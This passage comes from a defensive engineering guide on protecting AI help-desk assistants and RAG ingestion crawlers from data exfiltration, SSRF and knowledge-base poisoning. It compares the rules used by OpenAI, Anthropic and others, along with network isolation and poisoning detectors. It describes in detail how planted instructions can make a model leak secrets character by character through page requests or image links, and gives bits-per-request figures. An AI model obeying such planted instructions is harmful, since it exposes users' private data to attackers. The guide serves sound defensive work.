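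The amount of data each request can leak depends on the number of pages. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing one of *N* pages can carry log₂ *N* bits, so each request can carry about 5.2 bits with 36 pages and exactly 10 with 1,024. If the attacker sees *k* requests in order, they can distinguish *N^k* messages. The table gives the minimum number of requests needed to leak different kinds of data.

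| What the attacker wants to know | Possible answers | Bits | Requests with 36 pages | Requests with 1,024 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer has cancelled | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which of 1,000 cities the customer lives in | 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 | 1 |
| A six-digit login code | 1 million | 19.9 | 4 | 2 |
| An eight-character code of letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | 41.4 | 8 | 5 |
| A 40-character access key using 64 symbols | 2^240 | 240 | 47 | 24 |

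These are the best results an attacker could get. To send an eight-character code in five requests, the model would have to convert the whole code into a different number system and might make a mistake. With 1,296 pages, the attacker can assign one to every pair of characters, so the model needs only four requests and no arithmetic.

So the rule protects long documents much better than short facts. Copying a 2,000-character email one character at a time would take 2,000 requests, which somebody might notice, but finding out whether Ana has cancelled her subscription takes only one request.

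Limiting the number of requests limits how much data can leak. With 36 pages and a limit of five requests, the attacker gets at most 25.8 bits, enough for the login code but not for the eight-character code. Anthropic offers developers such a limit but sets none by default. The limit applies to a single turn of the conversation, so a planted instruction that lasts several turns could still leak the rest.

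### Would caching or a ban on repeat visits help?

Rehberger also suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes and reusing it, or preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Both interfere with an attacker who has one page per character. If the code is 7k7q, the attacker's server receives only one request for the "7" page.

Rehberger acknowledges that some data would still leak. For a random eight-character code drawn from 36 possible characters, the chance that all eight are different is (36 × 35 × … × 29) / 36^8, or about 43%. In those cases the model doesn't have to repeat a visit, so the whole code leaks. Otherwise, the attacker still learns which characters the code contains and the order in which they first appear.

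Radware's numbered links get around both defences because they use a separate page for each character in each position, so the model never has to visit a page twice. An eight-character code needs 8 × 36 = 288 pages, all of which the attacker must get into OpenAI's index. That is more work than indexing 36 pages, but an ordinary company website can have 288.

The public-index rule is much more effective against Paul's method, in which each page leads to a new set of pages. Covering every possible eight-character code would take 36^8 pages, or about 2.8 trillion, at the last level alone. Paul's site could generate these pages when Claude requested them, but OpenAI's crawler would have to record their addresses beforehand.

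### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, that prevents the attacker from seeing which pages the model opens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT in this mode browses only stored copies of pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The model can still follow a planted instruction to open the pages for "a", "n" and "a", but the attacker's server receives nothing. This works only if OpenAI fills the store independently of what users' agents ask for, because fetching a missing page on request would reveal the model's choice to the attacker.

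The protection limits ChatGPT considerably. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results may be out of date or missing. The setting turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and ChatGPT may not show images in its replies. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June, but says most users don't need it. Willison welcomes the setting but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default protection isn't robust against a determined attacker, a view supported by the leak through public pages.

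Lockdown Mode doesn't block every way data can leak, either. It has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an organisation's managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off connected apps, so administrators must decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises them to avoid actions whose effects an attacker might see. For instance, if the help-desk assistant could post comments on the public manual, it could publish Ana's email address there without fetching anything.

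OpenAI considers an action less risky if only trusted people can see its effect, but it can be hard to judge whether that is the case. Willison describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email users at their own address without approval. These emails could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened an email, the requests for those images carried data to the attacker, even though nobody else had access to the inbox.

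### Do the rules work in practice?

There is little public evidence about how well the rules work in a finished product. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested planted instructions that asked models to send out a secret. It reports no leaks in 48 valid trials of ChatGPT, while the model that OpenAI sells to developers leaked in up to 100% of trials. The researchers couldn't see inside ChatGPT and don't attribute the difference to a cause. Safe Url may have blocked the requests, or the model may have refused because of ChatGPT's own instructions. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. Even if the trials were independent, zero leaks in 48 would be compatible with an attack that works 6% of the time.

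The same experiments show why relying on instructions to the model is risky. A confidentiality policy that forbade revealing the secret "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero. A policy that named specific forbidden behaviours without this general clause allowed leaks in 48.8% of trials. A developer could easily write the second policy and think it stricter.

Evidence is mixed on whether filters can recognise hostile text. In *The Framing Gap*, a dedicated detector caught every reworded version of the attack and raised no false alarms. OpenAI says such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. Its example, an email disguised as a routine message about restructuring, worked in 50% of tests in 2025. The detector in *The Framing Gap* may have been tested on texts that were easier to recognise.

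A rule in code avoids this problem, but only where developers remember to use it. Rehberger reported the original image leak to OpenAI in early 2023, and OpenAI added its first check that December. He later found the check missing from ChatGPT's apps for Mac and iPhone, and he considers incomplete adoption a continuing risk. Open WebUI's developers also failed to use their shared check for internal addresses everywhere it was needed.

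### Why the crawler needs a different rule

These rules protect a user's data but don't by themselves keep an ingestion crawler away from internal servers. The nightly crawler has no conversation with a customer, so it normally has no private data to put in an address. The danger is that it will connect to the staff wiki, whose address contains no secret.

Checking links against a public index would probably block a direct link to 10.0.0.8, because an outside crawler can't load that page. But the check would still allow an indexed page on tips.example.net after the attacker had used a redirect or a DNS change to make it lead to the wiki, because the URL would be the same. The check would also block new pages of the manual until OpenAI's or some other outside crawler had found them, although the nightly crawler is supposed to collect new pages.

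Anthropic's rule about where an address came from would be even less suitable on its own. A company that copied only this rule for a fetching tool inside its own network would let any customer request the staff wiki by typing its address into the chat, because the user would have supplied the address. Anthropic blocks private addresses through a separate restriction, and its tool runs on Anthropic's servers rather than inside the software company's network.

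Browsing only stored copies, as in Lockdown Mode, keeps the assistant from connecting to the wiki. But a crawler still has to collect those copies, and the nightly crawler does this for the help-desk assistant.

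## How can an ingestion pipeline be protected, and at what cost?

If the nightly crawler runs on a network with no route to the staff wiki, it can't copy the wiki, even if a sitemap or redirect points to it. Network isolation is the strongest single defence against redirection attacks. It doesn't protect against a hostile comment in the manual, so the operator also has to limit what the crawler requests and check the text it brings back.

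The table compares five defences, assuming the operator has set each one up correctly. IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, requires a token.

| Attack | Host allowlist, checked on every request | No route to internal servers | IMDSv2 | Limits on size, depth and time | Holding new text for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link, nested sitemap or redirect to the staff wiki | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Keeps the text out of answers, but the request has gone out |
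| DNS answer that changes to the wiki's address | No effect, because the name is the same | Stops it | No effect | No effect | Keeps the text out of answers, but the request has gone out |
| Request to the metadata endpoint | Stops it, except through DNS | Depends on the firewall | Stops ordinary page requests | No effect | Keeps credentials out of answers |
| Attached file that makes the parser read the crawler's disk | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | May catch it |
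| Hostile comment on an approved page | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | May catch it |
| Approved domain that an attacker has bought | No effect | Protects internal servers only | No effect | No effect | May catch the new text |
| Endless pages, or a file that unpacks to gigabytes | No effect on an approved host | No effect | No effect | Stops it | No effect |

### Who may submit addresses, and which ones

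*Security of web scraping*, the Crawlee crawling library's own security guide, describes the riskiest arrangement as a crawler that accepts URLs from strangers and returns the pages to them. The help-desk operator can avoid this by letting only a few employees start a crawl, as LangChain also recommends. But anyone who can edit the sitemap can also add URLs to the crawl, so the operator should find out who at the hosting firm has that access.

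OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), guidance from a web security non-profit, recommends an allowlist that covers scheme, port and destination. For the manual, that means https, port 443 and docs.example.com. Requiring HTTPS also blocks the metadata endpoint, and the certificate check usually defeats a changed DNS answer.

OWASP advises against relying on blocklists or regular expressions (patterns for matching text), and says attackers have tools for bypassing blocklists. LangChain's filter_urls option uses regular expressions, so an operator should use it only to choose pages, and do the security check by comparing whole host names.

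OWASP also recommends turning off redirects. This is practical for one documentation site, because the operator can check the log and correct the address of any page that has moved. If redirects stay on, the crawler has to check each one before following it. Crawlee checks only the last host in a chain of redirects and rejects the chain if that host is wrong. If a chain passes through the staff wiki, the crawler still requests a page from the wiki, which could be enough to delete something.

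### What a host allowlist costs

The manual refers customers to browser makers' instructions for clearing cookies. If only docs.example.com is on the allowlist, the assistant can't draw on those pages, so the customer gets a poorer answer and nobody sees an error message. Subdomains cause similar gaps. For example, Crawlee's default rule keeps a crawl of example.com away from api.example.com. The operator could log refused addresses to see which hosts are worth adding.

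Someone then has to look after each added host. OWASP recommends giving firewall rules an owner and a lifecycle, and the same makes sense for an allowlist, because domains change hands. If 1% of the listed domains expired each year, a list of three would have one expire about every 33 years, while a list of 3,000 would have 30 expire every year. Checking by hand is easy for the short list but impractical for the long one.

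An allowlist also approves a whole server, regardless of who writes the text on it. If the list includes a large code-hosting site or an encyclopedia, it lets in text from everyone with an account there. Even the site that hosts the manual includes comments written by customers. The easiest remedy is to have the loader keep only the main body of each page and discard the comments, although a redesign of the site could break this without anyone noticing. Filtering also doesn't help if an attacker steals a technical writer's password, since the false text would then be in the main body.

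These measures suit a fixed documentation site much better than open web research. A documentation site has one host and known authors, and a missing page is easy to add. A research crawler exists to find sites that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI objects to strict lists because they produce too many warnings, but when a crawler runs overnight, nobody is there to see the warnings, and a strict list would make it miss most of the web. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, an allowlist blocked every attempt to contact the attacker, but the experiment didn't measure this loss of coverage.

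For open research, the operator therefore has to rely mainly on network isolation. Crawlee's guide says that letting a crawler follow links to any host is far less risky in an isolated environment. This holds for attacks on internal servers, but a wider crawl also collects text from more strangers.

### Why a network rule still works when the loader is wrong

A loader's own check has to work out where a request will go, and it can fail because of an unusual URL spelling, a redirect, a changed DNS answer or an unprotected function. Crawlee's guide gives the example of http://2130706433, which is the loopback address 127.0.0.1 written as a single number. A firewall between the crawler and the internal network doesn't have to work out the destination, because each connection that reaches it already has a plain IP address.

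An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-72848, the SitemapLoader flaw, by listing the staff wiki as a nested sitemap. If the crawler's network has no route to the wiki's address, 10.0.0.8, the connection fails. This restriction also covers a PDF parser that opens an address inside a file and a browser that runs a page's scripts, because their traffic leaves through the same network.

OWASP recommends putting the code that fetches remote pages in a separate network and denying all but essential internal traffic by default. A firewall between machines can't block connections within one machine, so a crawler can still reach an administration panel listening on the same machine's loopback address. Crawlee's guide therefore advises running the crawler on a dedicated machine or container, with no databases or other important services on it.

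A simple firewall rule can allow the public internet and block internal addresses. Restricting the crawler to docs.example.com is harder, because firewalls usually work with IP addresses, which the hosting firm may change without notice. An egress proxy, a server that all the crawler's traffic must pass through, solves this by checking each host name against the allowlist before connecting. With HTTPS, the proxy can normally read the host name but not the rest of the URL, so it can't limit the crawler to one folder.

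The proxy should have no route to internal servers either. Otherwise, an attacker who finds a mistake in its rules can reach those servers through it. The company should run the proxy itself or choose a provider it trusts, since a proxy can alter any page that the crawler fetches over plain HTTP.

The direct costs are modest if the crawler already runs in the cloud. Amazon, for instance, doesn't charge extra for security groups, its basic firewall rules for cloud machines. Most of the cost is staff time, especially when a legitimate fetch fails and someone has to work out which rule blocked it.

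According to AWS, security groups do not filter several kinds of traffic, including requests to the metadata endpoint and to Amazon's DNS service. An operator could block every internal range in a security group, see that the staff wiki is unreachable, and wrongly conclude that the machine's credentials are also safe. DNS lookups can also carry data out in a host name, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* says that filtering them requires a separate DNS firewall.

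### Protecting the metadata endpoint

IMDSv2 makes the metadata endpoint harder to read through a misdirected page request. According to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, it works as follows:

1. A program on the machine sends a PUT request, a type of request that page loaders rarely use, to ask for a token.
2. The service returns a token that lasts up to six hours. It refuses if the request has an X-Forwarded-For header, which proxies commonly add to show whom they are acting for.
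3. The program puts the token in a header of every later request for settings or credentials.

AWS chose to require a PUT request and a token, not just a fixed header, because it found many request forgery flaws that let attackers set headers as well as the address. AWS says the combination protects against "the vast majority" of such flaws, but it gives no figures.

The reply containing the token also travels in packets that normally expire before they leave the machine. But according to AWS's *IMDSv2*, machines started from the standard Amazon Linux 2023 image allow one more network hop so that programs in containers can reach the endpoint. On these machines, putting the crawler in a container does not cut it off from the endpoint by default, though an operator may assume it does.

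This extra hop makes no difference to a simple page loader, which can't send the PUT request. It matters if an attacker can run code in the crawler. A browser-based loader might be exposed even without that, because DNS rebinding can make a browser treat the endpoint as part of the attacker's own site, and scripts can send PUT requests to their own site.

A crawler that needs no cloud permissions is safer without the metadata service, which Amazon lets operators disable. If other software on the machine needs the service, a local firewall rule can limit it to certain user accounts. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* suggests listing the accounts that may use it rather than those that may not, because newly installed software then has no access until someone grants it. The Linux rules in AWS's examples disappear when the machine restarts unless the operator saves them. They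 also cover only the service's IPv4 address, so a machine with the IPv6 endpoint enabled needs a second rule.

### Secrets, parsers and limits

A crawler usually holds at least one credential, the password for the document store. An attacker who takes over the crawler could use that password to plant text in the store directly. The company can avoid this by having the crawler save pages in a folder on its own machine, where a separate indexing program inside the private network collects them. The indexer starts the connection, so the crawler needs neither a password for the store nor a route to it. Amazon's security groups automatically allow replies to any connection they have let in, so the crawler's replies need no extra rule.

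The same split helps with attached files. A parser only needs to read one file and write some text, so the company can run it in a container with no network connection and nothing else on its disk. A file that pulls in /etc/passwd would then get the container's copy, which contains nothing of interest. Starting a container for every batch of files makes ingestion somewhat slower, but the delay matters little if the job can run overnight.

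Crawl limits are easy to set, but developers can easily forget to set them. By default, Crawlee stops any fetch after 60 seconds and allows another 60 for the code that processes the page, but it doesn't limit crawl depth or the total number of requests.

The loader also needs a limit on how much a file can expand. Word and Excel files are ZIP archives, so a customer can attach a small one that unpacks to several gigabytes. Crawlee's guide advises counting the data as it is unpacked, because an attacker can falsify the size recorded in the archive.

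Limits can also cause damage. Suppose the manual grows from 800 to 1,100 pages while the crawler still stops at 1,000. If the nightly job deletes every page the crawl didn't reach, the assistant loses 100 pages that are still on the website. A crawl that hits a limit should therefore raise an alarm and leave the old pages in the store.

### Checking text before anyone can retrieve it

The network rules do not stop false or hostile text from an approved page. The simplest protection is to hold new text back until a person or program has checked it, but this makes answers less up to date.

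In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off. They added poisoned passages to a store of 600 newsgroup posts and counted how often searches returned those passages while the checking software had a backlog. The checks in this experiment always gave the right answer, so the results show the effect of timing alone.

| Policy for new text | Poisoned passages returned (median of five runs) |
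|---|---|
| Make it searchable, never check it | 49 |
| Make it searchable, remove it if it fails the check | 34 |
| The same, but hide it if the check isn't finished within a deadline | 7 |
| Check it first | 0 |

Checking first delayed clean text by 6.3 seconds, while the deadline policy made it searchable within 3 milliseconds. That difference may matter for a news feed, but the help-desk crawler runs once a night, so nothing it collects needs to be searchable before the check is finished.

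Making the check accurate is the harder problem. When Xu and colleagues replaced the perfect checks with a real detector, it caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages of the kind it was built to detect, but only 4 of 64 made with another method. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean passages. At these rates, an operator who relied on the detector alone would lose about a fifth of the manual and still be vulnerable to an attacker who used a slightly different method.

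Other detectors compare documents with each other. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that attackers often plant several similar documents so that a search returns more than one. It links documents that are unusually alike and flags any group of three or more that are all linked to each other. In one test, removing the flagged documents cut an attack's success rate from 97% to 6%.

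An attacker can evade CleanBase by using fewer or less similar documents. Jin and colleagues found that doing so made their attacks less successful, but *DenialRAG* (2026) describes an attack designed to work with a single document, which can't form a group of three. A product manual could also cause false alarms, since its pages for versions 3, 4 and 5 may be nearly identical.

A filter can admit only known documents, without assessing their text. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a filter that excluded any document whose hash was not on a register. It was the most effective layer tested, and no poisoned passage got past it directly. But LightRAG also stores descriptions of the people, things and relationships in each document. The filter didn't cover these descriptions, and every attack that still worked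 came through them. An operator can close this gap by applying the filter before indexing, so that LightRAG never creates descriptions of unregistered documents.

The filter can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine one, so somebody has to register each new document. This is realistic for the help-desk manual, because the company's own writers could register each page when they publish it. They could also send the text straight to the store, which would make the crawler unnecessary. That is probably the safest arrangement for a company's own documentation, if the hosting firm's software can export the text.

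If the company keeps the crawler, it can compare each night's pages with the previous night's. A writer can review five changed pages in a few minutes. If 400 pages change at once, someone has either redesigned the site or taken it over, and the old index should stay in use until a person finds out which. A subtle change to one page on a busy day could still get through.

### Deleting what a bad fetch brought in

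The company can remove bad text only if it knows which passages came from which fetch. Xu and colleagues store the document, source, version and crawl batch with every passage. For a crawler, the record should also include the final address after any redirects, so that leaked internal text is easy to find.

In Xu and colleagues' test, deleting by source, by batch or by individual document removed every poisoned passage. Collateral removal of clean text was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by document. Deleting one document is enough only if the operator knows that nothing else is affected. If an attacker has had a writer's password for a week, removing only the page a customer complained about would leave any other poisoned pages in place.

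A deleted passage may remain on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 records from ChromaDB, a popular database for embeddings. The database no longer returned them, but all 500 embeddings were still in its index file. The researchers could turn some of them back into rough text. They recovered a correct name or place from 9 of 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the data.

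This attack requires access to the database's files or a backup, so a customer chatting with the assistant can't carry it out. The attack matters if the crawler stored something like the engineers' private phone numbers. The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion. This reduced recovery to zero in their tests, but it works only if no copy of the key remains on the disk.

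Deleted records can also affect later searches. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that a deleted record can leave distorted search paths that new records inherit. For an 800-page manual, the simple fix for both problems is to build a new index from clean pages, then delete the old files and any backups that contain the leaked text. A company with hundreds of millions of passages can't do this every time something goes wrong.

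### When the crawler has to read an internal wiki

Suppose the company also wants an assistant that answers employees' questions from the staff wiki. If the same crawler collects the manual and the wiki, it needs a network route to the wiki. A customer's link to 10.0.0.8 then works again, because the firewall treats that address the same whether the crawler got it from the operator or from a comment.

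Allowing the crawler to reach only the internal host it needs limits the damage. GitLab, a code-hosting platform, sends automatic messages to addresses that its users choose. According to its *Webhooks and insecure internal web services*, it has refused private addresses by default since version 10.6, and administrators have been able to permit particular internal hosts since 12.2. A similar rule that permitted only the wiki would keep the crawler away from the administration panel, but it wouldn't protect the wiki itself.

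The company should therefore run two crawlers with two indexes.

| | Public crawler | Internal crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | docs.example.com | The staff wiki |
| Can connect to | The egress proxy | 10.0.0.8 on one port, and nothing on the internet |
| Fills | The customer index | The staff index |
| Who can search the index | Customers and staff | Staff |

A link from the manual to the wiki now fails because the public crawler has no route there. A link from the wiki to tips.example.net fails because the internal crawler can't reach the internet.

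A cheaper design keeps everything in one database and labels each passage "public" or "internal", but a single search written without the label filter would show internal text to a customer. With separate databases, the customer assistant has no password for the staff database, so a mistake in a query can't expose internal text.

The internal crawler should log in to the wiki with a read-only account, so that it can't delete a page by following a link. The account should also see only pages that every employee may read. Otherwise the staff assistant might quote the human resources team's notes to anyone who asks.

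The separation is lost if the staff assistant searches both indexes for one question, because a hostile comment from the manual can end up in the same input as private text from the wiki. An instruction in the comment could then make the model put that text in the address of an image. To prevent this, the company can limit each question to one index, which makes the assistant less useful, or remove images and outside links from the assistant's replies. The second option seems a minor loss for most help desks.

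### Loaders that nobody maintains

VulnCheck lists no fixed version to install for CVE-2026-72848, which affects langchain-community, a package that was already unsupported. LangChain stopped maintaining it in 2026 and archived the code. LangChain has put a similar notice about ending maintenance on its JavaScript community package.

The official replacement is a separate package for each provider. When VaibhavBhinge asked in *Recommended migration path for tools and integrations following the langchain-community sunset* how to move a production system, the reply pointed to packages for specific model companies and databases. This works well for a database whose maker has a reason to keep the package up to date, but a general sitemap loader has no such company behind it.

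That leaves many users with forks, their own copies of the code. In Aashishkumar-07's thread *Langchain-community sunset*, another developer reports keeping one to apply future fixes, and Aashishkumar-07 worries that people will repeat each other's work. A company that renames its fork may also get no warning about the next flaw, because tools that warn about vulnerable packages usually look them up by name and version.

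Users of SitemapLoader have several ways out:

- **Isolate it.** Moving the existing crawler to a network with no internal route protects the wiki without any change to the code. This is the best thing to do first.
- **Patch a fork.** Applying the loader's existing check for pages to nested sitemaps, before fetching them, closes this particular flaw.
- **Move to a maintained crawler.** Crawlee applies its host rule to sitemaps as well as links, but the operator still has to set limits and isolate it.
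- **Write a small loader.** For one site with a simple sitemap, a short program that sends every request through one protected function may be enough. The company then has to maintain it.

A patched fork of the loader makes sense as a stopgap, but over several years it will probably cost more than replacing the loader, because someone has to read every new advisory and decide whether it applies.

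### A configuration for the help-desk assistant

The settings below are for a manual of about 800 pages. The numbers are starting points, and the operator should adjust them after watching a few normal crawls.

```text
PUBLIC CRAWLER
  Start address    the sitemap at https://docs.example.com
  Who can start it the schedule and two named employees
  Allowed          https, docs.example.com, port 443
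  Applies to       pages, nested sitemaps, attachments
  Redirects        off; log them for the morning
  Network          no internal route; egress proxy only
  Metadata         disabled
  Credentials      none
  Limits           1,500 pages, depth 3, 20 MB per file,
                   60 seconds per request, 2 hours in total

PARSER
  Network          none
  Disk             only the files it is parsing
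  Unpacked size    200 MB per file
  Keeps            main text and writers' attachments
  Discards         comments and customers' attachments

INDEXER
  Collects from    the parser's output folder
  Records          first and final address, time, hash, crawl
  Stops if         a crawl hits a limit, or more than
                   80 pages have changed or disappeared
  Rebuilds index   weekly, and after any bad fetch

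CUSTOMER ASSISTANT
  Searches         the customer index only
  Fetching tool    none
  Replies          no images; links to docs.example.com only
```

Leaving out the fetching tool prevents the attack in which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian got models to request internal pages, but the assistant then can't look up a browser maker's latest instructions. If customers often ask about those instructions, a writer can add a short version to the manual.

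Discarding customers' comments loses some useful tips. The company could have a writer move the best ones into the manual, where they would go through the same review as everything else.

The operator should also test the setup, since many of the flaws in LangChain and Open WebUI were in code that already had a check. The operator can run a decoy web server on the internal network and add its address to a test copy of the manual, once as a link, once as a nested sitemap and once behind a redirect. If the decoy's log shows a request from the crawler, the crawler can probably reach the staff wiki too. To test the firewall separately, the operator can repeat the crawl with the loader's checks turned off.
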